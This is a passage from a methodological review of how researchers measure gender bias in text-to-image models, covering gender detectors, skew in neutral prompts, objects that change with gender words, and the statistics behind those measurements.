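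Smaller checks give mixed results. One of the two researchers behind *Newer Is Not Fairer* looked at 50 pictures and agreed with the face classifier DeepFace on 48. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) reports that CLIP closely matched human labels on generated people. In *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023), CLIP and DeepFace agreed on 84 per cent of 140 people in pictures of doctors, which the study interprets as a sign that CLIP is largely unbiased. But DeepFace classified 13 of the 140 (9 per cent) as women, while the reported precision and recall imply that CLIP classified about 33 (24 per cent) as women. For pictures of two people, *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024) reports that FairFace agreed well with human labels, but a question-answering model showed almost no agreement with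 them.

A detector may also use the surroundings, as the captioning models did when they inferred a man from a laptop. If it labels a blurred figure a woman because she stands in a kitchen, it creates the association that the study is meant to measure. Girrbach and colleagues reduced this risk by cropping the picture to each person before using a question-answering model, InternVL2-8B, to classify gender. The model classified 228 of 229 people correctly in a separate set of human-labelled pictures. However, clothes remain visible in the crop, and the test pictures did not come from the five image models in the study.

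People can easily sort most generated pictures by gender. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) labelled 15,000 pictures of hospital staff by hand and had to replace only 68, which showed nobody or people of both genders. It attributes this to the six models drawing people with strongly marked sex characteristics. *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025) gives the same reason for the close agreement between its three authors, whose difficult cases were mostly people in surgical masks, space helmets or protective gear. Labellers therefore agree partly because the pictures are stereotyped, and they might agree less if models began to draw a wider range of people.

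### Appearance and the two-gender limit

Zhang and colleagues' objection to judging gender from appearance applies to all of these methods. Girrbach and colleagues accept it for photographs of real people, who should be able to state their own gender, but reply that a generated person doesn't exist, so a label can't misidentify anyone. This is a good answer to the worry about harm to the person in the picture, but it also means that the counts measure only perceived gender. They can show how often viewers will see a woman, but not whether a model ever depicts a trans woman, whom viewers may see simply as a woman.

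Most studies also allow only two gender labels. Lyu and colleagues justify this by noting that the detectors they tested offer no others. Girrbach and colleagues argue that current image models don't draw features that clearly indicate a non-binary gender. To test this, they added "nonbinary" to the possible labels, and InternVL2-8B applied it to 332 of about 5.7 million detected people. They also inspected a sample of the 302,829 pictures they had set aside because nobody's gender was recognisable. It contained people in shadow, distant or blurred figures, infants, body parts and creatures, which supports leaving these pictures out. The count of 332 is weaker evidence because, as they note, models like InternVL2-8B rarely use the "nonbinary" label. Non-binary people also have no single look that such a detector could search for.

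A model can satisfy the definition with half women and half men, or with 40 per cent of each and 20 per cent people whom viewers would place in neither group. Research on other genders has mostly taken a different approach. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023), for example, examines the harms that image models can do to trans, non-binary and other non-cisgender people, and considers how they would like to be represented.

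### From jobs to everyday scenes

The early studies concentrated on jobs and tested models that are now several generations old. Cho, Zala and Bansal built DALL-Eval (2023), a benchmark that compares pictures from neutral and gendered job prompts. It scores a prompt by counting +1 for each man and −1 for each woman and taking the average, so the invented result above would score +0.6. Lyu and colleagues later adopted this score. Luccioni and colleagues (2023) examined about 150 occupations in Stable Diffusion and other models and found mostly white men. They compared groups of pictures without giving each one a gender label. Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found that job prompts in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion produced pictures that matched old stereotypes.

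Girrbach and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends to ordinary life. They took activities from American crowd workers' descriptions of what they had recently done, places from a database of scene types, objects from a dictionary database and jobs from US labour statistics. They put these into templates such as "a person working as" followed by a job, and varied the opening words between "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague". For each of these five versions, they generated 40 pictures with each of five open models: Flux, Flux-Schnell, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They dropped a prompt for a model if fewer than 100 of that model's 200 pictures for it were usable.

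They then grouped similar prompts into clusters. Each percentage of women below is an average over the five models and all prompts in a cluster.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Pictures kept | Clusters with the most women | Clusters with the fewest women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 1,405 | 62% | baby care 88%, crafts 85%, shopping 83% | football 2%, mowing 3%, car maintenance 8% |
| Places | 737 | 76% | schools 68%, childcare 60% | car-related places 7%, baseball grounds 7% |
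| Objects | 500 | 64% | underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | metal objects 21%, vehicles 26% |
| Jobs | 575 | 94% | nursing 96%, veterinary work 90% | installation 0%, construction 1% |

Men were the majority overall, but the size of the skew differed across the four kinds of prompt. It was most extreme for jobs, most of which produced only men. It was mildest for objects, where the share of women varied but was most often around 40 per cent, and few objects always appeared with one gender. Places produced far more men than women, and only schools, childcare, student housing and shops produced more women. A study restricted to jobs will therefore overstate a model's overall gender skew, though it will correctly show that the skew is towards men.

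Women were the majority of people doing laundry (68 per cent), washing dishes (66 per cent) and making beds (65 per cent), but only 5 per cent of those working on the outside of the house. Among activities related to paid work, women were the majority only in teaching, work with animals and writing. They made up 46 per cent of people applying for a job, 34 per cent of those doing regular work and 24 per cent of those in a cluster about money in general, which included worrying about it.

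Some results don't match stereotypes. The models drew men with musical instruments 73 per cent of the time, although the flute and the violin, which people associate with women, had the highest shares of women among the instruments. A general tendency to draw men can apparently outweigh a specific association with women. The prompts fell in much the same order for all five models, and the larger models were not noticeably less biased than the smaller ones.

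These figures call for some caution. The cluster for activities of parents and sons, with 2 per cent women, contains the word "son", so those prompts weren't neutral. Cluster averages can also hide differences. Shops as a whole had 55 per cent women, but the places with clear majorities of women were mostly for fashion and beauty, such as dress shops and wig shops. The figures also leave out more than a third of the pictures for activities and objects.

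The choice between "a person", "someone" and the other openings made little difference in Girrbach and colleagues' study, but in Balestrio's it was enough to switch GPT Image 1.5's default from men to women. The two studies used different models and different kinds of prompts. Balestrio's prompts contain almost nothing but the word for the person, whereas Girrbach and colleagues' also include an activity, place, object or job that can determine the gender.

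### Searching for skewed prompts

However long a list of prompts is, it covers only what its compilers thought of. Plitsis and colleagues automated the search. A language model, Mistral 7B, writes a prompt word by word under instructions not to mention gender. At each step, the program keeps the partial prompts *s* with the highest values of

log P(*s*) + λ log *q*(*s*)

The term P(*s*) is the probability that the language model assigns to the prompt, and it keeps the prompt readable. The term *q*(*s*) is the probability that the picture will show the chosen gender, averaged over several samples of starting noise. Small classifiers estimate it from the image model's internal activations. The weight λ sets how strongly the search favours skewed pictures over natural wording.

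Plitsis and colleagues produced 100 prompts with each method, removed those that revealed the gender, and generated ten pictures for each remaining prompt. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two versions that other researchers had altered to reduce bias. One has a partly retrained text encoder, and the other, DiffLens, intervenes while the picture forms.

| Prompts | Share reported | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Retrained version | DiffLens version |
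|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | men | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Language model alone | men | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Search for men | men | 91% | 76% | 67% |
| Search for women | women | 66% | 42% | 71% |

The retrained version looks balanced on the hand-written prompts, but the search found other prompts that produced 76 per cent men. The search failed to skew the results towards women. Its prompts "for women" produced 42 per cent women, compared with 51 per cent for the hand-written prompts.

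Small additions to a prompt had large effects on the gender of the people shown. An artist was a man in 58 per cent of pictures. Adding "focusing intently" raised that share to 79 per cent, while an "ethereally beautiful" artist was a woman in 84 per cent of pictures. When Plitsis and colleagues fixed the job in advance, their search raised the share of women among engineers from 21 to 68 per cent.

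Some of the prompts the search found are not neutral. At the higher setting of λ, between 10 and 22 per cent revealed the gender and had to be removed, and one of the published examples still describes a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being". Another has no gender indicator but puts an engineer in a red dress with a pearl, and few people would be surprised that it produces women. A search of this kind also looks for the worst cases, so its percentages don't describe what ordinary users get. It is useful because it shows that a balanced score on a fixed list of prompts may hold only for that list.

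### Grammatical gender

In many languages a neutral prompt is hard to write, because every noun has a grammatical gender. The French for "a guard", *une sentinelle*, is feminine even when the guard is a man. Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, used such words to separate the effect of grammar from that of stereotype. In each of five languages (French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian), they collected 40 nouns whose grammatical gender conflicts with the gender people associate with the idea. They put the nouns into four templates and generated pictures with DALL-E 3, Flux 1.1 Pro and Ideogram v3, using English and Chinese translations as controls. Three question-answering models labelled the pictures, and at least two had to agree.

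With grammatically masculine nouns, men made up 73 per cent of the people on average, compared with 22 per cent for the English translations, and the increase was significant in all 15 combinations of language and model. Feminine nouns raised women's share only from 28 to 38 per cent, and the effect was significant in seven of the 15. With DALL-E 3, feminine nouns sometimes lowered women's share. German feminine nouns produced 25 per cent women, compared with 53 per cent for their English translations. Saeed and colleagues suspect that companies' efforts to reduce bias in English have raised the English figures for women, and note that feminine nouns had a clearer effect when compared with the Chinese control. They acknowledge that their data can't prove this explanation.

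Another weakness of the English baseline is that Saeed and colleagues translate the masculine German noun *Wildfang* as "tomboy", which by definition means a girl. Some of the gap between 22 and 73 per cent may therefore come from English words that are less neutral than the originals. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since masculine nouns still had a large effect among occupations alone.

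### Changing the scene around a job

Most job prompts don't specify a setting. Kolli and colleagues' ContextBias tests whether what models associate with 92 jobs stays the same when the scene changes. Each job appears in prompts with no scene, with a fitting activity and place, and with an unrelated activity and place. Four models (FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image) produced 66,240 pictures, and GPT-5-mini recorded 30 attributes of each, including gender, clothing and lighting. On a sample of 1,200 pictures, its answers matched the consensus of three human annotators 83 per cent of the time.

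For some jobs, the scene made almost no difference to gender. Dancers were women in at least 98 per cent of the pictures from every model, and nurses in 99 per cent. Carpenters were men in at least 97 per cent and mechanics in at least 94 per cent. The rates usually differed by no more than five percentage points between a fitting scene, an unrelated scene and no scene.

Kolli and colleagues rank such associations by a consistency score, which divides an attribute's overall percentage by one plus the range, in percentage points, between the three conditions. An attribute present in 99 per cent of pictures scores 99 if the range is zero and 16.5 if it is five points, a difference that a few pictures can cause. Nurses score 32 and dancers 80, although nearly all the pictures of both show women, so the percentages and ranges are more informative than the ranking. The published gender examples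 were chosen to illustrate persistence, so we can't tell from them how many of the 92 jobs behave like this.

The effect of unrelated scenes on Bias Intensity across all 30 attributes depends on the order of averaging. Bias Intensity rose from 0.452 to 0.499 when Kolli and colleagues pooled the jobs first, but fell from 0.724 to 0.694 when they calculated it for each job and then averaged. They attribute this to unfamiliar scenes pulling different jobs towards the same default picture, without making the pictures of any one job more alike.

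These results appear compatible with those of Plitsis and colleagues, who could shift the gender of an engineer or a scientist with a few words. Their automated search looked for wording that might evoke a stereotype, while Kolli and colleagues deliberately removed scenes that might do so. It appears that moving a mechanic to an unrelated place leaves the default gender unchanged, while adding details that the model associates with women can override the default in other jobs.

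### Commercial models

A commercial product may rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. Hammad and Sowah noticed that OpenAI's system rewrote every prompt they sent to DALL-E 3. "A Doctor" became a long description of a South Asian woman in a white coat. When they asked for no changes, the system still returned a description of a Middle Eastern man. DALL-E 3 drew mostly women for 28 of their 30 prompts, and women made up 82 per cent of the surgeons and 78 per cent of the CEOs. When the rewritten prompt specifies a gender that the user's prompt didn't, the gender comes from the rewriting step rather than the image model, but the product as a whole still turns a neutral prompt into pictures that are mostly of women.

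*The Digital Mirror* reports the opposite for DALL-E 3. Women appeared in only 47 per cent of the pictures for jobs that are over 90 per cent female in Finland, and in 3 per cent for jobs with roughly equal numbers of women and men. Different prompt rewriting or a change to the model between the two tests could produce such a reversal. A figure for "DALL-E 3" is therefore of little use without the test date and the prompts that the image model actually received.

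Newer products have been measured less often, and mostly with small samples. For the five jobs where the open models were most skewed, *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports 68.5 per cent men from OpenAI's GPT-image-1, against 84.5 per cent from the Stable Diffusion models, but this rests on 20 pictures per job. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney drew men in 73.9 per cent of 134 pictures for 67 occupations. The share was 82.1 per cent when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7 per cent when it described the work instead. With one picture per prompt, these results are informative in total but not for single occupations.

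Balestrio's audit is much larger, with 1,600 pictures per model, and covers GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as available on 28 January 2026. Gemini drew women at least 86 per cent of the time for each of the four phrases, so its default hardly depended on the wording, unlike GPT Image 1.5's. Because none of the prompts mentions a job, an activity or a place, the audit did not test how much a building site or a nursery would change the result.

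## Gender-to-context bias: what else changes when a gender word is added

To measure gender-to-context bias, researchers compare the contents of pictures whose prompts differ only in the gender indicator. For an object *o*, such as a handbag, the basic quantity is

D(*o*) = P(*o* | feminine prompt) − P(*o* | masculine prompt)

If handbags appear in 12 per cent of the pictures for "a woman holding an item" and in 3 per cent for "a man holding an item", D is 0.09, or nine percentage points. The prompt specifies the gender, but a person or a program has to recognise the objects in the pictures.

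Like Wu and colleagues, Mannering (2023), in *Analysing Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models using Object Detection*, used the same seed for matching prompts, so that only the gender word changed. Sharing the noise also makes the estimate of D more precise. Let *A* be 1 if the woman's picture contains the object and 0 if it doesn't, and let *B* be the same for the man's picture. Then

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

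Pictures that start from the same noise tend to resemble each other, which makes the last term larger and the random error smaller. Researchers still need many pairs, because the gender word may add a handbag with one seed and remove one with another.

### From captions to object counts

Wu and colleagues presented the most detailed study of this kind, which covers Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, at a conference in 2024. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) gives a longer account of the same experiments. The experiments used prompt triplets drawn from four caption collections and a set of ChatGPT-generated sentences about professions. Each prompt in the two smallest sets was run with five seeds to make up for the sets' size.

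| Prompt set | Triplets | Seeds per prompt | Pictures per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 418 | 5 | 6,270 |
| COCO | 51,219 | 1 | 153,657 |
| TextCaps | 4,041 | 1 | 12,123 |
| Flickr30k | 16,507 | 1 | 49,521 |
| Profession | 811 | 5 | 12,165 |

Three programs then found the objects in each picture. RAM listed the objects that were probably present, Grounding DINO drew a box around each, and Segment Anything traced its outline. This produced a count of every object for the neutral, feminine and masculine prompts. Wu and colleagues analysed these counts in three ways.

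They began with a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those one would expect if the gender word made no difference:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum runs over every object and every kind of prompt. The p-value is the probability of getting a χ² at least this large by chance. It was below 0.00001 for every prompt set and model, for the triplets as a whole and for every pair within them.

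The test's p-values are too small because it treats detected objects as independent, when many appear together. A picture with a picnic basket, for example, will often have a blanket and plates as well. The detector's labels also include "beard", "mother" and "businessman", which are bound to change with the gender word. Some difference between the counts was therefore inevitable, and the test can't show how much of it comes from the rest of the scene.

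The next measure, co-occurrence similarity, compares pictures within a triplet. Wu and colleagues wrote the objects in each picture as a list of counts, *v*, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists for each pair of matching prompts. They then averaged over all *N* pairs:

*s* = (1/*N*) Σ cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ′)

The result is 1 if the two pictures contain the same objects in the same proportions and 0 if they have no objects in common. For COCO prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.0, it was 0.512 between pictures for "person" and "woman" and 0.531 between pictures for "person" and "man". The masculine pictures were closer to the neutral ones in all 15 combinations of prompt set and model, by 0.014 to 0.043. Wu and colleagues don't give a figure for "woman" against "man", which would measure gender-to-context bias most directly.

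Finally, they calculated a bias score for each object, adapted from the one that Zhao and colleagues had used for photographs:

*BS*(*o*) = *C*(*o*, masculine) / [*C*(*o*, masculine) + (*N*ₘ/*N*𝒻) × *C*(*o*, feminine)]

*C* is the number of times the object appears, and *N*ₘ and *N*𝒻 are the numbers of masculine and feminine prompts. A score of 1 means the object appears only with masculine prompts, and 0 means only with feminine ones. In Mannering's counts, which come from equal numbers of masculine and feminine prompts, Stable Diffusion drew 38 ties for the masculine prompts and 5 for the feminine ones, so ties score 38 / (38 + 5) = 0.88. Handbags appeared 7 and 25 times, so they score 0.22. If there had been twice as many feminine prompts, the 5 ties would have counted as 2.5, and ties would have scored 0.94.

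### Which objects lean towards women or men

Clothing had the most extreme scores, as one would expect. With the Flickr30k prompts and Stable Diffusion 2.0, Wu and colleagues found scores of 1 for suspenders and 0.01 for bikinis. The same pictures also showed differences beyond clothing:

| Leaning feminine | Score | Leaning masculine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| family | 0.11 | baseball team | 0.91 |
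| salad | 0.22 | skateboarder | 0.89 |
| meal | 0.25 | golfer | 0.86 |
| child | 0.31 | | |
| cotton candy | 0.31 | | |

A score of 0.11 means that families appeared about eight times as often for feminine prompts as for masculine ones. Children appeared a little over twice as often for feminine prompts. Wu and colleagues interpret these results as an association of women with caring for others and of men with sport.

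The scores don't measure how common an object is. Wu and colleagues included a Flickr30k object if it appeared at least 20 times for one kind of prompt. An object that appeared 20 times for masculine prompts and twice for feminine ones would score 0.91, a difference of only 18 appearances in 16,507 pictures for each kind of prompt.

In the Profession set, an object needed only five appearances to be included. Wu's chart for Stable Diffusion 2.0 shows the ten most masculine objects in that set, including forklifts, cellos, dough and clouds, and all ten score 1. An object with no real gender association and only five appearances would turn up with just one gender about one time in 16. The detector found hundreds of kinds of object, so a few perfect scores will occur by chance, and the one for clouds may well be among them.

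Some differences may come from the detector. "Baseball team", "skateboarder" and "golfer" are labels for people, so a detector that has learned to associate these sports with men may use them less often for women in similar pictures. In the COCO pictures, "softball" is among the labels most skewed towards women. Stable Diffusion may have drawn different games, or the detector may have given different names to the same game. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the detector could affect their results.

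The clearest sign of a detector error is "cocktail dress". In the TextCaps pictures it has a score of 1, meaning that it appeared only for masculine prompts, while "dress" has a score of 0.09. The detector probably applied the label to men's evening wear, since Stable Diffusion 2.0 is unlikely to have drawn men in cocktail dresses and women in other dresses.

Wu and colleagues compared the detector with human judgement, using 100 pictures whose prompts contained 346 nouns. People and the detector both found 227 of these nouns in the pictures, and the detector reported eight that people didn't see, so about 97 per cent of the prompt nouns it reported were correct. It also missed things that people could see, most often "woman" (ten times) and "street" (seven). But this check covered only nouns from the prompts, and the most interesting results concern objects that the prompts didn't mention.

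### Objects that the prompt names and objects that the model adds

To find out where the differences arise, Wu and colleagues sorted objects by two criteria: whether the prompt named the object, and whether a word in the prompt had guided its part of the picture. For the second, they used the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word influenced each region. They counted a pixel as belonging to a word if its weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, passed a threshold of 0.35. They then calculated

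coverage = (pixels shared by the object and the word's region) / (pixels in the object)

An object counted as guided if a word's region covered more than 70 per cent of it. For people the threshold was 25 per cent, because a word such as "woman" may mainly influence the face while the detector outlines the whole body. The prompt about young women having a picnic at the park during daytime gives an example of each group:

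| Group | In the prompt? | Guided by a word? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly guided | yes | yes | picnic |
| Implicitly guided | no | yes | basket |
| Explicitly independent | yes | no | park |
| Implicitly independent | no | no | grass |
| Hidden | yes | no matching object found | daytime |

Depending on the prompt set, 87 to 98 per cent of Stable Diffusion 2.0 pictures had at least one added object that was implicitly guided, and 58 to 63 per cent had at least one that was implicitly independent.

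Wu and colleagues repeated the chi-square test within each group. These are the p-values for feminine against masculine prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.0:

| Prompt set | Explicitly guided | Explicitly independent | Implicitly guided | Implicitly independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 0.774 | 0.940 | < 0.00001 | < 0.00001 |
| COCO | < 0.00001 | 0.234 | < 0.00001 | < 0.00001 |
| TextCaps | 0.990 | 0.551 | < 0.00001 | < 0.00001 |
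| Flickr30k | 0.541 | 0.897 | < 0.00001 | < 0.00001 |
| Profession | 0.643 | 0.684 | < 0.00001 | < 0.00001 |

The objects the model added differed by gender in every set, while those named in the prompt mostly did not. The other two versions of Stable Diffusion showed much the same pattern. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model follows explicit instructions equally well for both genders but relies on the gender word when it fills in the rest of the image.

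The result for added objects is convincing, but the result for named (explicitly guided) objects is less secure. In COCO, by far the largest set, these objects did differ between women and men with all three models. The smaller sets may have had too few pictures to reveal a small difference. Their p-values are also suspiciously high. For TextCaps, the test of all three prompt versions together gave 0.999, 0.998 and 0.993 with the three models, and independent samples would rarely be so alike. The p-values are probably this high because a named object, such as an umbrella, appears in most pictures whatever the gender word is. The counts then vary much less than the test assumes, so the test can miss real differences.

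The scores for added background objects varied between prompt sets. In COCO, basements and cabinets leaned masculine, while dinner parties and passenger trains leaned feminine. In TextCaps, grass and fields leaned masculine, but parks leaned feminine. Grass, fields and parks can look much the same, so the labels may again partly explain this difference. Aprons, which scored 0.33 in the GCC pictures, fit a stereotype more clearly.

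Wu and colleagues also tested a single prompt, "person looks at the falling balloons at the conclusion", generating neutral, feminine and masculine versions with 1,000 seeds each on Stable Diffusion 2.0. The objects again differed significantly between every pair of versions, and so did the two groups of added objects, so a few odd prompts can't have produced the whole effect. The test provided no further evidence about named objects because each of those groups contained fewer than five kinds of object.

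### Clothing, with and without an instruction

Zhang and colleagues looked only at clothing and accessories, and found that naming an item in the prompt doesn't always remove the gender difference. They combined "a woman" and "a man" with 16 situations, such as sitting at a table or riding a horse. Each of three models generated five pictures per prompt, or 80 per gender. Three workers answered questions about every picture, such as "Do you see a person in a dress?", and the majority answer counted.

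For each of the 15 items, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the frequency for men from the frequency for women, which gives D as defined above. Their overall score, called GEP for "gender presentation differences", is the average size of these gaps, regardless of direction:

GEP = (1/15) Σ |D(*o*)|

They then named one item in each prompt, as in "a man in boots standing on a skateboard", and calculated the score again.

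| Model | GEP, no item named | GEP, item named |
|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A GEP of 0.07 means that an item's frequency differed between women and men by seven percentage points on average. Dresses and skirts were more common for women, while suits, shirts and slacks were more common for men. Jeans were more common for women with DALL-E 2 but for men with Stable Diffusion, so these differences don't always follow a shared stereotype.

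The scores in the first column call for caution because chance alone can produce a gap between genders. If an item truly appeared in 9 per cent of pictures for both genders, 80 pictures of each would still show an average gap of about four percentage points. CogView2's score of 0.02 is therefore no evidence of a difference. It is low partly because the model drew few recognisable items, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

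When the prompt named the item, the average gap grew for all three models. None of them could draw a man in a dress, and CogView2 and Stable Diffusion had trouble drawing a woman in a tie. The models also drew boots and gloves more reliably for women than for men, a difference that hadn't been visible before. DALL-E 2 had the smallest gap because it usually drew the item named. When asked for jeans, shorts or suits, it drew them in at least 97 per cent of the pictures for both genders.

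These results qualify Wu and colleagues' finding about named objects. The captions in Wu and colleagues' study mostly mentioned objects such as umbrellas, horses and tables, which don't conflict with either gender word. Zhang and colleagues combined every item with both genders, including pairs that were probably rare in the training data. A model can therefore draw an umbrella mentioned in the prompt equally reliably for women and men and still fail to draw a man in a dress.

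Paying people to inspect thousands of pictures is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues also built an automatic method. For each item, they trained a small classifier on CLIP's representations of sentences with and without the item, then applied it to CLIP's representations of pictures. The classifier scores ranked the six results in the table in the same order as the human scores did. They were less reliable for single items, especially where the true gap was close to zero.

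### Whether "person" resembles "man"

Wu and colleagues also compared whole pictures, without identifying any objects. They measured cosine similarity between the text embeddings of matching prompts, between the compressed pictures at the end of denoising, and between representations of the finished pictures from three image-recognition networks (ResNet, CLIP and DINO). They also used SSIM, which compares the visual structure of two pictures region by region. Wu later repeated most of these comparisons with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The table gives the results for GCC prompts, with "person" versus "woman" first in each cell and "person" versus "man" second.

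| Stage | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | 0.909 / 0.931 | 0.980 / 0.982 | 0.998 / 0.998 |
| End of denoising | 0.770 / 0.798 | 0.767 / 0.790 | 0.741 / 0.755 |
| Picture, SSIM | 0.516 / 0.543 | 0.543 / 0.571 | 0.512 / 0.522 |
| Picture, ResNet | 0.848 / 0.859 | 0.847 / 0.864 | 0.837 / 0.845 |
| Picture, CLIP | 0.794 / 0.808 | 0.797 / 0.817 | 0.774 / 0.775 |
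| Picture, DINO | 0.543 / 0.576 | 0.545 / 0.581 | 0.666 / 0.676 |

From denoising onwards, the neutral version is closer to the masculine one than to the feminine one in every row, perhaps because most of the neutral pictures show men. The conference paper's summary, "For Stable Diffusion, person = man", is too strong, because the neutral pictures also differ a good deal from the masculine ones, and the two comparisons differ by a few hundredths at most.

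The trend is also not fully consistent across datasets and models, although *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* describes it that way. Across the three older models, five prompt sets and six picture measures, the masculine pictures were closer than the feminine ones to the neutral pictures in 83 of 90 comparisons. Six of the seven exceptions are CLIP comparisons for COCO and Flickr30k, where the feminine pictures were slightly closer with all three models. With Stable Diffusion 3, the masculine pictures were closer in 16 of 20 comparisons.

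Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias originates in the text embedding and continues from there. The figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 fit this explanation, but for the Profession prompts on versions 2.0 and 2.1, "person" was equally close to both gendered embeddings (0.8578), and the images still leaned masculine. The same is true of most prompt sets with Stable Diffusion 3. The text embedding may still contribute, since an average similarity can hide differences that affect the image, but these averages don't show that the bias begins there.

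The Stable Diffusion 3 results come from Wu's thesis, which used 100 neutral prompts from each set and three seeds per prompt. They suggest that the resemblance between "person" and "man" persisted despite a change of architecture. Without object counts, they can't show whether families and baseball teams are still associated with the same genders as in Stable Diffusion 2.0, a model from 2022.

### Association tests, smiles and head position

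T2IAT, a test that Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, also compares neutral pictures with gendered ones. It adapts the implicit association test, which psychologists use to measure how readily people connect two ideas, such as men and science. Wu and colleagues average over thousands of varied captions, while T2IAT compares chosen pairs of subjects, such as science and art. It can show that neutral pictures about one subject are closer to their masculine versions than neutral pictures about the other are, but not which details make them closer.

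Object detectors also miss differences in facial expression and head position unless they have labels for them. Sun and colleagues (2024) examined 15,300 DALL-E 2 images of people in 153 occupations and found that women smiled and tilted their heads down more often than men, especially in occupations where most workers are women. Wu and colleagues, whose detector had a label for smiles, found a similar difference in smiling.

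The two findings rest on different kinds of evidence. Wu and colleagues changed the gender word, so they can attribute the additional smiles to it. Sun and colleagues used prompts that named only an occupation, then compared the women and men in the resulting pictures. They found an association, which counts as gender-to-context bias only if adding "female" or "male" to the same prompts would produce the same difference.

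### Statistical significance and the size of a difference

A tiny p-value may mean only that the sample was large, as in the earlier example of the umbrellas. Suppose an object appears in about 10 per cent of pictures and each gender has *n* independent pictures. The smallest gap that reaches the usual threshold of 0.05 is roughly

1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / *n*)

For GCC, with 2,090 pictures per gender, this is 1.8 percentage points. For COCO, with 51,219, it is less than 0.4.

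Mannering's study shows what can go wrong when researchers use the p-value itself as a measure of bias. Mannering combined 50 vague templates, such as "things owned by a man", with the words "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", and generated 1,000 pictures each with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL-E mini. The YOLOv3 object detector then counted the objects in them. Stable Diffusion drew more ties, bicycles and baseball bats for the masculine prompts and more handbags, bowls and cups for the feminine ones. The chi-square test gave a p-value of 0.000009 for Stable Diffusion and 0.04172 for DALL-E mini. Mannering treated a higher p-value as less bias, and so judged DALL-E mini the less biased model.

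The detector found 459 objects other than people in Stable Diffusion's pictures but only 160 in DALL-E mini's, where many objects were too unclear to recognise. This could explain DALL-E mini's higher p-value, because fewer objects lead to a higher p-value even if the bias is the same. Mannering mentions this possibility and also suggests that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias in DALL-E may explain the result. The second explanation fails because OpenAI didn't make DALL-E mini. The models hardly differed on ties, the object with the clearest gender lean. Stable Diffusion drew 38 ties for masculine prompts and 5 for feminine ones, and DALL-E mini drew 33 and 5.

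Cramér's V is a measure of size that one can calculate from the same counts. For a comparison of two groups, it is

*V* = √(χ² / *N*)

where *N* is the total number of detected objects. It ranges from 0, when the two groups have the same mix of objects, to 1, when they have none in common. If every count doubles, χ² doubles too, but *V* stays the same. Without the detected people, Mannering's counts give a *V* of 0.48 for Stable Diffusion and 0.56 for DALL-E mini, which reverses the ranking.

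The reversal isn't reliable either, because *V* is inflated when a few detections are spread over many kinds of object. Even if the gender word had no effect, *V* would be about 0.33 for Stable Diffusion and 0.50 for DALL-E mini. Stable Diffusion is clearly above its chance level, but DALL-E mini is only slightly above, with a p-value of about 0.11 when people are excluded. The study therefore can't establish which model is more biased overall.

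For single objects, different measures can also produce different rankings. Here are three invented objects, each with 10,000 pictures per gender:

| Object | Pictures of men with it | Pictures of women with it | Bias score | Gap in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trophy | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.3 | about 0.00002 |
| Laptop | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 30 | practically 0 |
| Tree | 5,200 | 4,800 | 0.52 | 4 | about 0.00000002 |

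The trophy and the laptop have the same bias score, although few users would notice the difference in trophies. The tree has a much smaller p-value than the trophy but almost no lean toward either gender. Readers could tell these cases apart if a study reported the bias score together with the object's frequency for each gender. A confidence interval for the gap between the two frequencies would also show how precisely the study measured it. Researchers who use the same seed for both prompts can narrow that interval by analysing the pictures in pairs.

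Knowing how much any change of wording alters a picture would help researchers interpret changes to a whole scene. Replacing "man" with "guy" will also move some objects around. If replacing "man" with "woman" changed the objects no more than that, the result would be little evidence of an effect of gender, however small its p-value. Researchers could also hide the people in the pictures and test how often a classifier correctly predicts the gender word from what remains, much as LIC does for captions. An accuracy of 90 per cent, for instance, would mean that the gender word had changed the scene in most pictures.

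## How the two biases are related, and cases that fit neither

A model can have either bias without the other. Suppose researchers test two models with the prompt "a person at home" and its gendered versions, and count the women and the kitchens. All the figures in this table are invented:

| | Women in pictures for "person" | Kitchens for "woman" | Kitchens for "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 50% | 60% | 20% |
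| Case B | 10% | 40% | 40% |

Case A has only gender-to-context bias. The neutral prompt produces as many women as men, but kitchens are three times as common for "woman" as for "man". Case B has only context-to-gender bias. Nine in ten people generated from the neutral prompt are men, but the gender word makes no difference to the room.

### Neutral pictures as a mixture of gendered ones

Now suppose that a neutral prompt produces a mixture of the pictures that the two gendered prompts produce. If *p* is the share of women and *K* stands for a kitchen, then

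P(*K* | neutral) = *p* P(*K* | feminine) + (1 − *p*) P(*K* | masculine)

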